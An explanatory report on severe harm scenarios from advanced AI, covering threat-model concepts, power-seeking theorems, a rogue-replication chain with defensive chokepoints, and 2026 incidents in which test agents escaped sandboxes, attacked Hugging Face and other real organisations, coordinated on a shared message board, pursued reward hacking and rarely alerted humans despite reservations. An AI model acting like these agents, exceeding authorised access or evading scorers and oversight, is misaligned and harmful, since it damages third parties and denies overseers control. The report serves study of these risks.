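# Harm scenarios from advanced AI that researchers take seriously, and the case for planning early

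## What a harm scenario is and where these ones came from

A harm scenario, also called a threat model, describes how an AI system, or someone's use of it, could lead to a specific severe harm. Mathematicians wrote early versions in the 1950s, about machines that did not yet exist. Today AI companies use harm scenarios to decide which abilities to test for before releasing a model. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) report that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (models that can do many kinds of task, such as those behind chatbots) calls on the companies that sign it to model such risks.

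Most of the scenarios belong to one of four families. In unilateral resource acquisition, an AI system obtains money, computing power, access or influence that no responsible person authorised. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain decisive power over humanity against its will. In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in work, government and culture, without any seizure of power. In misuse, a person or group deliberately uses AI to cause severe harm, whether as a weapon or as a means of seizing power.

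The families overlap. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) sort risks by cause but admit that this is imperfect because many of the 1,600 or more AI risks that other researchers have catalogued don't fit into a single category. For instance, someone who tampers with a model's training is misusing it and may also create a system with aims of its own.

### Basic terms

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that grew out of the 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park, describes two ways this happens. First, developers may train a system on a goal that only approximates the one they have in mind. In one experiment, human feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that they were right, but did not make them more accurate.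 Second, a system may learn the wrong thing from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place; when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. "Aim" here means what a system's behaviour tends towards, and does not imply consciousness or ill will.

Loss of control occurs when people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Misalignment alone is not loss of control. An early version of one leading chatbot threatened a user with blackmail, which nobody had intended, but its developer could still alter or withdraw it. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases in which regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. They also distinguish an active form, where AI systems undermine the people and tools overseeing them, from a passive form, where people rely on AI so heavily for important decisions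 that they gradually lose control.

In misuse, by contrast, the danger comes from the user, and the system may work exactly as its designers planned. The term "threat model" fits these cases best because it implies a hostile actor. For the same reason, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) prefers "risk model" for the wider class of scenarios. This report uses either term for both kinds.

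An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. Grey and Segerie call a disaster catastrophic if it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population, and existential only if humanity could never recover its full potential. By these definitions, the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe, was catastrophic but not existential.

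### What makes a scenario concrete

The claim that AI could destroy civilisation is too vague to check. Touzet and colleagues say a well-formed scenario should name the hazard that starts the sequence and the conditions that must already hold. It should then list the intermediate events in causal order, including human actions, mark the points where a safeguard may succeed or fail, and state the final harm. A reader can ask four questions about any scenario: who acts, with which capability, by which steps, and at what point does the result become irreversible?

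One of their illustrations starts when a developer releases, with too few safeguards, a model that can devise highly convincing phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into handing over passwords or other sensitive information). The path then branches on whether someone adapts the model for attacks, whether existing defences detect the new method and, if they fail, whether the attack reaches critical national infrastructure. The outcomes range from a minor disruption to a widespread power failure. Engineers call this kind of diagram an event tree. Defenders can use it to find where to intervene, and sceptics can use it to identify which step they dispute.

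Companies often work in the other direction. Meta's safety framework starts from catastrophic outcomes and maps the causal pathways that could produce them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) faults Meta for not identifying the individual steps of each pathway precisely enough. This weakness is common, and Touzet and colleagues find that public examples tend to concentrate on one field, such as cyberattacks, and seldom cover the whole chain from hazard to harm.

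Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for scenarios in which an AI system itself escapes control. The system must have capabilities sufficient to undermine human control, it must have a propensity to use them that way, and people must deploy it where it has, or can gain, the opportunity. An agent with access to cloud computing could create new computing resources for itself, while a customer-service chatbot would not have that opportunity. All three conditions must hold, so evidence of a capability is only part of the case for such a scenario.

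The evidence on capability also dates fastest. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, with little human direction. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could reliably finish some programming tasks of about half an hour, but lacked the capacity for the sustained autonomous work that loss of control would require. By May 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete, half the time, tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. METR warned on its page "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models" that its current tasks do not give reliable measurements beyond that length, and developers have since released stronger models. The two figures measure different things, because succeeding half the time is a lower bar than succeeding reliably,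 but February's description of agents no longer holds.

Scenario writers leave the question of irreversibility vague more often than any other. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its incident response scheme on the difference between control that people could regain at extreme cost and control that they could never regain. Even a permanent loss of control need not mean extinction, because humanity might survive with a marginal role in a world it no longer directs.

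Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish three permanent endpoints: extinction, irrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, which could coexist with material prosperity. In their path to disempowerment, institutions transfer important decisions to AI, people's real influence erodes, and the realistic means of restoring it disappear. Handing over decisions does not by itself reach this endpoint, because people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. The scenario becomes irreversible when those are gone. The power failure in the phishing example falls well short of these endpoints because engineers can restore a grid. Anyone who claims it could become existential would need to explain why recovery would fail.

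### Where the scenarios came from

Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, described in 1951 how thinking machines might learn and improve. He concluded that they would soon surpass human abilities and that "we should have to expect the machines to take control." Muehlhauser (2012) includes the passage in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments.

In a 1959 report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, the statistician Irving John Good, a wartime colleague of Turing's, reasoned that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" of improvement would follow. He thought it might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Good (1965) developed the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. A machine that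 surpassed people in every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it would be the last invention humanity needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Good opened the paper with the claim that human survival depended on building such a machine early.

After Good's argument about how capable a machine might become, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro examined how such a machine would behave. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), published in a conference volume in February 2008, he argued that sufficiently advanced goal-seeking systems of any design would show certain tendencies unless their designers counteracted them. In a talk that March, later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the deliberately harmless example of a robot built to play chess. The robot can't play chess if it is switched off, so it would act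 to prevent anyone from switching it off. It would also copy itself onto other machines and take resources. Researchers now call these instrumental goals, meaning goals pursued because they help achieve another goal.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote a book about these ideas, *Superintelligence* (2014). In its best-known scenario, a single machine far ahead of every rival takes over the world. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, moved towards problems that engineers could study directly. Sienicki and Sienicki connect the paper with research on unintended side effects, badly specified rewards, differences between training conditions and later ones, and the difficulty of supervision. They caution that such work can establish that a particular kind of failure happens, but does not give a probability of extinction.

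From 2019, more writers described scenarios that do not depend on a single dominant machine. Paul Christiano's essay *What Failure Looks Like*, published that year, is about control slipping away across many systems. Grey and Segerie now treat systemic risks as a category of their own. These risks arise from the way AI becomes part of economies and political systems, and can occur even if no individual system behaves badly. Sienicki and Sienicki also reject "rogue AI" as a stand-in for every mechanism, and include careless organisations and competitive pressure among the causes. Even a good objection to Bostrom's story therefore does not apply to many of the later ones.

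### A scenario is not a forecast

A scenario describes how a harm could come about, and a forecast gives the probability that it will, usually by some date. Good made both. He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and he was wrong. That error is a reason to doubt his judgement of timing, but it is little evidence about what would follow if someone did build the machine.

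Touzet and colleagues treat describing scenarios and estimating risks as separate tasks that depend on each other. Researchers need scenarios to define what they are estimating, and they need the estimates to weigh one danger against another. The arithmetic is simple, but people who rely on intuition err in both directions, guessing too high or too low.

Take a story of five steps, each 80% likely given that the earlier ones have happened. Every step sounds safe to assume. The probability of the whole story is

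0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33,

or about 33%. A sixth step at 80% would bring it down to 26%. Yet the extra detail tends to make the story more convincing. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy: people rate a combination of events as likelier than one of the events alone. A related bias, the availability heuristic, leads people to judge an event by how easily an example comes to mind, and Touzet and colleagues warn that it affects experts too, who may give too much weight to a recent and vivid failure.

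The multiplication works only with conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have happened. Suppose five safeguards each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all five fail together once in 100,000 cases. But they might share a weakness, such as a model that behaves differently when it detects a test. If that weakness defeats all five in one case out of a hundred, the chance of total failure is about a thousand times higher. Touzet and colleagues give the example of phishing attackers, who learn from their first hundred failures. An analyst who treats each attempt as independent will underestimate the chance of an eventual breach.

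The opposite error is to dismiss the danger because each story is improbable. If ten stories are mutually exclusive and each has a 1% probability, there is a 10% chance that one of them happens, even though a sceptic can correctly say of any single story that it almost certainly won't. If the sceptic then completely refutes one story, and the relative odds of all other outcomes stay the same, the chance that one of the remaining nine happens only falls to 9 in 99, or about 9.1%.

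This second calculation is easy to abuse, because anyone can invent an eleventh story, assign it 1% and raise the total. Stories that overlap must not count twice, and each 1% needs a reason behind it, which vivid detail does not provide. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that every step in a story requires its own evidence, and that evidence for one step does not count as evidence for the others.

To lower the probability of a whole class of scenarios, a critic has to find a step that those scenarios share. Some of the experts Bengio and colleagues cite try to do this by arguing that AI systems will never develop the abilities needed to undermine human control, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. If true, either claim would rule out most scenarios of active loss of control, but not misuse, where the system may be doing what its user asked, or gradual disempowerment, where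 people themselves hand over the decisions.

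## Why an AI might acquire resources nobody granted it

Unilateral resource acquisition is when an AI system obtains resources that no responsible person authorised. Most cases would be small and easy to undo, but researchers study them because many scenarios of lost control include this step. A system that its developer can't switch off must be running on somebody's machines, which someone or something has to pay for.

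### Where the line falls

Suppose a company gives a purchasing agent $5,000 for cloud servers, and the agent spends $4,900 on servers that turn out to be useless. The money is wasted, but the company approved the spending. If a criminal instructs an agent to empty other people's bank accounts, the agent takes money without any right to it, but the case belongs under misuse because a person intended the theft.

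Coding errors are harder to separate from deliberate acquisition. If a faulty loop in a program rents 1,000 servers where ten would do, nobody authorised the other 990, but the program did not select them as a means to anything. A useful test is whether the program would still rent extra servers if they did not help with the task. The faulty loop would, whereas an agent that rents servers because they speed up its work would stop.

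Permission can also be unclear. A manager who tells an agent to finish a job "whatever it takes" has probably not agreed to let it use another department's machines, which she has no authority to offer. Approval that an agent gets by misstating its reasons should not count either, because the person agreed to something else.

The seriousness of a case depends less on the amount taken than on whether a person could have refused beforehand and can still take the resource back. An agent that asks for more computing time has not acquired anything, and the person it asks can refuse. An agent that finds idle machines on the company's network and moves part of its job onto them gives nobody that chance. This may cost a few dollars of electricity, and an administrator who notices can end the job in a minute. An agent that earns money, rents servers from an outside firm and copies itself onto them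 is far more serious, because its developer cannot stop those copies by closing an account.

### The argument from instrumental goals

In 2012 Nick Bostrom generalised the argument behind Omohundro's chess robot. He argued that many intelligent systems are likely to pursue certain intermediate goals, because these would help them achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Philosophers call this claim instrumental convergence. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) lists the usual candidates: survival, resources, information, better reasoning, keeping options open, and protecting one's final goals from change. Tarsney suggests that most or all of them are forms of power, meaning the ability to influence what happens.

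Applied to resources, the argument needs four premises:

1. The system selects its actions according to how well they serve some goal.
2. More money, computing power or access would help it reach that goal.
3. The system is capable enough to work this out and to obtain the resources.
4. Nothing else in its goals, its training or its surroundings makes the acquisition a bad choice.

A system that meets all four conditions will acquire the resources. Not every AI system meets the first condition. Tarsney points out that language models are not particularly goal-directed on their own. Developers make them goal-directed by placing them inside programs that turn a user's instruction into a plan and carry it out. They have a commercial reason to do this, because such systems can replace human labour.

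Whether the second premise holds depends on the goal. An agent that has to sort 50 names has little use for another data centre, whereas an agent told to raise profits can always use more money. Whether the third premise holds can change as systems improve.

Most of the dispute concerns the fourth premise. A system may have other aims that conflict with taking resources, its developer may have trained it to respect limits, or the chance of detection may be too high. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore treat the argument as conditional. Extra resources could become instrumentally useful to a system, depending on how people built it and the constraints it operates under.

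Tarsney identifies two further steps between this tendency and a catastrophe. Developers would have to be unable to tell, before release, whether training had removed the tendency, and a system with superhuman abilities that valued power would have to endanger humanity.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

For years the argument rested on examples like the chess robot, and critics replied that its proponents were attributing human ambition to machines. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) answered this objection with mathematics that does not refer to ambition.

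They used a standard model called a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, the actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for being in each state. A policy specifies which action to take in each state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. A number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward one step later counts compared with the same reward now. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state *s* as

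power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)].

Here V\*(*s*) is the largest total reward that an agent can collect starting from *s*, with later rewards discounted. The formula subtracts R(*s*), the reward for *s* itself, because the agent is already there and cannot control that reward. The average is over many possible reward functions, each representing a different goal. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Power in this sense is how well an agent could do from a given position, averaged over the goals it might have.

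A simple example shows where the tendency comes from. An agent can move either to outcome A, where it stays, or to a hub, from which it can go on to B, C or D and stay there. If we know nothing about the agent's goal, we might draw the values of the four outcomes independently from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best, and three of the four lie beyond the hub, so going to the hub is the better move in 75% of draws.

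If the values are uniform between 0 and 1, A's value averages 0.5 and the best of B, C and D averages 0.75. By the formula above, these averages are also the power of A and the power of the hub.

The result changes if the hub costs something to reach. Let the cost be 0.25 and let *m* be the value of the best outcome beyond the hub. The move now pays only if A is worth less than *m* − 0.25. The density of *m* is 3*m*², so the probability is

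∫ 3*m*²(*m* − 0.25) d*m*, taken from 0.25 to 1, ≈ 0.501.

The agent is now about as likely to prefer A as the hub. If reaching the hub takes 0.5 off the payoff, the hub is the better move in only 27% of draws. Risk has a similar effect. If reaching the hub takes nothing off the payoff but one attempt in three fails and leaves the agent with nothing, the attempt is worth making in 0.75 × 2/3, or half, of draws. A defender who can't change what a system is trying to achieve can therefore change what it is likely to do, by reducing what it would gain from unauthorised resources or by making attempts to take them likely to fail.

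Turner and colleagues' theorems take any assignment of values, without random draws, and count how many ways of rearranging it favour each action. Four different values can be assigned to A, B, C and D in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the highest value lies beyond the hub. More generally, if the options behind one action contain a copy of the options behind another, and the environment meets some further conditions, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the action with more options as favour the other. This is what Turner and colleagues mean by "most" reward functions.

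Turner and colleagues then apply the result to shutdown. Models of this kind often represent being switched off as a single state with no exit. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward could end up in that state or in any of the others, and for most reward functions one of the others is better. They illustrate this with Pac-Man. If a ghost is to the left, going left ends the game, while other directions keep thousands of later situations within reach. For most reward functions the best policy keeps the player alive, even though few of those functions resemble the game's own score.

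Even in the model, an agent sometimes does better by choosing the option with less power. Turner and colleagues construct a case in which going north keeps three final states within reach, while going north-east keeps two of those three. When the states' values are drawn from a uniform distribution, north has more power, 0.75 against about 0.67. But north-east is optimal with probability two-thirds, because it is the shorter route whenever the agent's favourite state is one of the two that both routes reach.

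The proofs cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely. In most real tasks, an agent can observe only part of its environment, and trained systems seldom behave optimally. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but they state that they have not mathematically proved that superintelligent systems would seek power.

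### Trained systems are not random draws

The 75% figure is the probability for an observer who has no idea what the agent values. If a developer successfully trains a system to value A, the system will go to A every time, even though 18 of the 24 possible arrangements favour the hub.

This is the central point of Thorstad's critique in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He imagines choosing between helping an old woman across the street and robbing her. If someone swapped the values he attaches to the two results, the new values would favour robbery. Adding blackmail and murder to the options produces many more arrangements of values that favour crime. None of this makes him likely to commit a crime, because his upbringing did not assign his values at random. He thinks a system that can learn about morality from reasonably good, if imperfect, training data is similarly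 unlikely to end up with arbitrary values.

Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. The disagreement then depends on how reliably training produces the intended aims, which cannot be resolved with the theorems because their model does not include training.

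Thorstad grants that training sometimes goes wrong, and cites an agent that learned to collect keys and ignore the chests it was supposed to open with them. But he argues that such examples come from very simple systems, and that modern language models understand what people want much better. He told GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to suppose that it was superintelligent and that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would infect every living person with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons.

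A language model's grasp of morality is weak evidence of how it will behave as an agent. Its answer to a question about a plan can differ from what it does over hundreds of steps with access to tools, and a system can represent human values accurately without acting on them. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, a paper from May 2026, reports that frontier AI agents have already attempted to copy themselves out of their environments in controlled evaluations. These attempts show that a model's grasp of morality does not reliably restrain it, though they do not establish that a system would go on to seek power over humanity.

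Tarsney offers a different reply to the sceptics. An agent might be averse to seeking power for its own sake, and so leave useful resources alone. But an observer who knows nothing about the agent's values has no reason to think aversion more likely than attraction, so there may still be an overall tendency towards power. He adds that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. This reply holds only to the extent that we really are ignorant of the agent's values. Tarsney does not claim that the goals of actual systems will be close to random, and he leaves open whether developers will find it hard to align them.

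### Counting options and comparing power

The counting itself also has a problem. Thorstad asks what would happen if designers replaced the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of connected states that an agent can enter but never leave. Every state in it is harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem favours going there, and designers could solve the shutdown problem by telling their systems about it.

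A defender of the theorem could answer that an intelligent agent would see that all these states are much the same. Thorstad has some sympathy with this answer, but points out that if many near-identical states count as roughly one, we can infer little about behaviour from the number of states in a model. The original conclusion about shutdown then loses its support too.

The small case has the same weakness. If B, C and D are three labels for one result, the hub is the better move in half of all draws, not three-quarters. The objection weakens the claim about money or computing power less, because these make substantively different results possible. Still, nobody can read a probability off a diagram without first checking whether its options really differ.

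Tarsney avoids some of these difficulties by dropping the theorems' model of states and rewards. He represents a position by the set of lotteries it makes available, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible final outcome. If one position offers every lottery another does, plus some extra ones, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose it. If the extra lotteries extend the set in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose that position, and would even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to reach it. More of an all-purpose resource, such as money, energy or computing power, might have this effect, although Tarsney calls that an idealisation.

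Real choices are seldom structured so neatly, because pursuing one thing usually means giving up another. Tarsney proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what agents with unknown goals will probably choose. For example, an agent might choose between two positions when there are ten possible outcomes. In the first position, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 25%, leaving the other nine at about 8% each.

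| What the agent values | Chance of success if it can rule out one outcome | Chance of success if it can favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Any outcome except one | 100% | 92% |
| One outcome only | 11% | 25% |

An agent that is easy to please prefers to rule out the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please prefers to favour the outcome it wants. Nobody can predict the choice from the amount of power on offer without knowing something about which kind of agent it is.

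It is easier to predict whether an agent will seek power when absolute or near-absolute power is within reach. An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome with certainty, so no agent that maximises expected value could do better, whatever its goal. Near-absolute power would be almost as attractive, unless the agent's prospects were already very good or it had to give up a great deal in the attempt. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence helps predict the behaviour of future systems if they have a good chance of gaining such power. If they live among many rivals, as powerful people do today, it may reveal relatively little. The mathematics offers little guidance in ordinary cases, such as an agent that could take a few idle machines, because the agent is nowhere near absolute power. The way systems behave in tests and in use is much better evidence for these cases.

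### Having options is different from disempowering people

Thorstad separates three claims that are easy to confuse: resources may help an agent reach its goals, the agent may pursue them, and it may pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Similarly, very few people who want money also want to rule the world.

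The theorems don't close this gap. In them, a powerful agent is one in a good position to reach its goals, and Thorstad notes that an agent might seek such a position to benefit humanity or save the whales. It also isn't obvious that taking away people's power would keep more options open. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that doing so might close some off by leaving fewer agents to interact with. The small case doesn't settle this question, because it contains only one agent, so nobody else could lose anything when that agent goes to the hub.

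Tarsney agrees that one agent can gain power without another losing it. He imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any one of them could change the toppings just by asking. Each has absolute power over the order without reducing anyone else's. But if they want different toppings and refuse to give way, one person can be sure of an outcome only if the others cannot prevent it. Turner and colleagues say they do not yet understand when power-seeking would disempower other agents.

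Thorstad criticizes the strongest of the three claims. He finds it unsurprising that artificial agents would seek power in the weak sense of a better position to reach their goals. His critique therefore weakens the inference from instrumental goals to an existential catastrophe much more than it weakens the expectation that some agents will take computing time or access they were not given. That expectation assumes a much smaller lapse, closer to using a colleague's idle machine than to robbing a bank.

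### Rogue replication

Unauthorised resources become far more dangerous when a system can use them to run more copies of itself. METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed a threat model of this kind in 2023 and returned to it in 2024 under the name "rogue replication". Kinniment, Sato and colleagues list the abilities it requires in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023). A system must be able to make money, turn money or other resources into computing power, install and improve itself on new machines, and recognise when a strategy has failed and try another. Their definition leaves out escaping from the developer, because someone might leak or steal the system. According to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Anthropic's version of the threat model gives more weight to exploiting security flaws,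 deceiving people and surviving without human help.

Put together, the abilities and the circumstances form a chain, and defenders can try to break it at each link.

Before a model can copy itself to outside computers, its weights must leave the developer's control. Weights are the numbers that training produces and that a computer needs to run the model. Developers can restrict who and what may read them and watch for large transfers out of their networks. Open-weight models have no such defence, because anyone can download them. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) names obtaining the weights as a barrier that a rogue frontier system would face, since it would have to take or recreate its own, but that a person who deliberately releases a self-copying agent would not.

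The copies then need suitable hardware. The most capable models may require many specialised machines, which relatively few companies rent out. Those companies can check who their customers are and investigate unexplained workloads. Smaller models run on more ordinary computers, but they are less able to carry out the other steps.

An AI might also acquire income, for example from freelance work or cybercrime. Banks, payment firms and freelance platforms can demand proof of identity. In 2023, METR's test agents often failed at tasks as basic as opening an email account, although that result is now three years old. A more capable system might also pay people to act for it, in which case identity checks alone would add to its expenses but not stop it.

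Finally, the copies must multiply faster than people remove them. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 copies each cost $1,000 a month to run and earn $1,200. The surplus pays for 20 more copies. If defenders shut down a quarter of the 120 each month, 90 remain and the population shrinks. If they shut down only a tenth, 108 remain, and at that rate the population doubles about every nine months. Anything that raises the copies' costs, lowers their income or speeds up their removal can turn growth into decline.

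Grey and Segerie are more pessimistic. They write that once a system can replicate reliably, shutting down servers becomes ineffective, because copies can spread across the world's infrastructure and conceal what they are doing. The arithmetic suggests that this is too strong as a general rule, since every shutdown still removes copies and the revenue they would have earned. But it may well be true of copies spread over many hosting companies and countries, where no single authority can order them all removed.

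In August 2025, Grey and Segerie estimated that an AI would need to be able to complete tasks that last weeks to hold out against such efforts. GPT-5 could then complete tasks of about two hours and 17 minutes with a 50% success rate. METR's later estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was at least two working days, which narrows the gap considerably, but a replicating system would have to succeed repeatedly while people tried to stop it.

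Kinniment and colleagues argue that if every step in this chain held, it would be much harder to set an upper limit on what the system could do. Testers would have to consider thousands or millions of copies running for years. The copies could spend their income on improving themselves, and at that scale even crude methods such as blackmail could cause great harm.

A defence that breaks a necessary link protects only against the routes that use it. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that analysts must also look for alternative routes. For instance, excellent security for one company's model weights doesn't stop someone from stealing a comparable model from a competitor. Checks by hosting and payment firms would still apply to the stolen model if enough firms carried them out.

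## What AI agents have done without permission

If the argument from instrumental goals is right, some AI agents will take resources nobody gave them. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models, each disclosed cases in which agents had attacked real people or organisations.

All of these agents were taking cybersecurity tests. In a typical test, the tester hides a piece of data called the flag on a protected machine, and the agent has to break in and retrieve it. The agent works in a sandbox, a computing environment separated from other systems. Testers want to measure the most a model can do, so they switch off the filters that block dangerous requests in the public version. The agents had been told to attack the target in the test, and the dispute is over why they attacked other targets.

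### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In early July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to exploit one specified flaw in one program and was told that any other approach would fail. Some went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 95% of these agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend for its products. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

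This was probably impossible for many agents. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for other ways to pass. They had no direct internet access, but they could install software from a shared server inside OpenAI's network. On 8 July, some discovered they could leave messages there. About 1,200 agents eventually used the main message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files.

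Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had also read the published paper on ExploitGym, and concluded from it that an automated scorer would examine the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up such a check, and as METR understands it, the agents could have scored full marks by submitting the calculated flags. Instead, hundreds of them spent days trying to defeat the check they expected.

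During some of this work, agents got out of the sandbox and onto the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the shared server. There they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. Between 11 and 13 July they used these, along with weaknesses in Hugging Face's own systems, to run commands on 41 of its production servers and download four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part. They also took over a cloud environment that somebody else had rented, used it as a base, and stored tools and credentials in a stranger's account on another service.

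Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as an ordinary customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in its own research systems, which agents had also broken into. Staff traced this to ExploitGym, found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had left behind, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) highlights that Hugging Face had already cancelled the credentials, which is how OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible.

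Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier signals that the company missed or failed to act on. In May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board. On 27 June, an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but those on call advised that the run did not need to stop.

### What the agents were trying to get

Fortune (2026) reported in July that the models had been looking for test answers in Hugging Face's datasets. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, gives much the same explanation and describes the attack as reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend.

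Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, came to a somewhat different view after spending six days at OpenAI's offices. They studied about 1,300 transcripts, which are records of each agent's actions and written reasoning. They also had 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour classified by motive, and an agent could have more than one.

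| Motive in the agent's written reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials in general | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive was to understand the scorer for about 60 of them, and to find solutions or other agents' records for about 30. Keeping answers off the internet would do little to prevent agents from investigating how their work is marked, though it might have been enough if they had only wanted answers.

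Many of the agents recognised that they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server, not Hugging Face. At least one refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. But METR found that such reservations rarely changed what agents did. It searched the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none alerted one.

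The figures on motive are uncertain. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, and they had no time to check the motive labels in detail. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and METR cannot rule out that it gave a misleading picture. METR also had no access to the research model. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text, but METR states that the text notes any omission important to its conclusions.

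OpenAI attributes the behaviour to training. In one exercise, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the interface had no function for this. The agent explored its environment, found a way to take full control of the machine, and changed the time. It received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that this kind of probing increased during a training run that contributed to the research model.

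This explanation is plausible, but it rests on OpenAI's own analysis, because METR's investigation did not cover training. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would fix the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

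### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own past tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Across six of these runs, models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models had been told that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the environment.

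Claude Opus 4.7 was asked to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. In four runs it had trouble reaching the fictional target, attacked the real company instead, and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real but carried on. Anthropic says the model did so because it assumed the real company was part of the exercise, but describes that reasoning in only two of the runs.

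Claude Mythos 5 found a document telling the fictional company's developers to install a software package that did not exist. It wrote a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. To open a PyPI account it needed an email address, and for that it needed a phone number. It tried several ways to get money for a number and failed, then found a free email provider that worked. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that company to go further into the company's systems.

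Early in the run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026.

An unreleased research model failed to reach its intended target, then scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the application was real.

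The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time it published had not noticed anything. Anthropic found no evidence of a model "pursuing a goal of its own" and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That description fits the research model, which acted on false information and stopped once it knew better. It fits Opus 4.7 less well, because that model continued despite having correct information.

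### The institute's 122 runs

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools. They did not have to break out of anything to get online, and nobody had told them that the internet was fake. AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, and its *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs.

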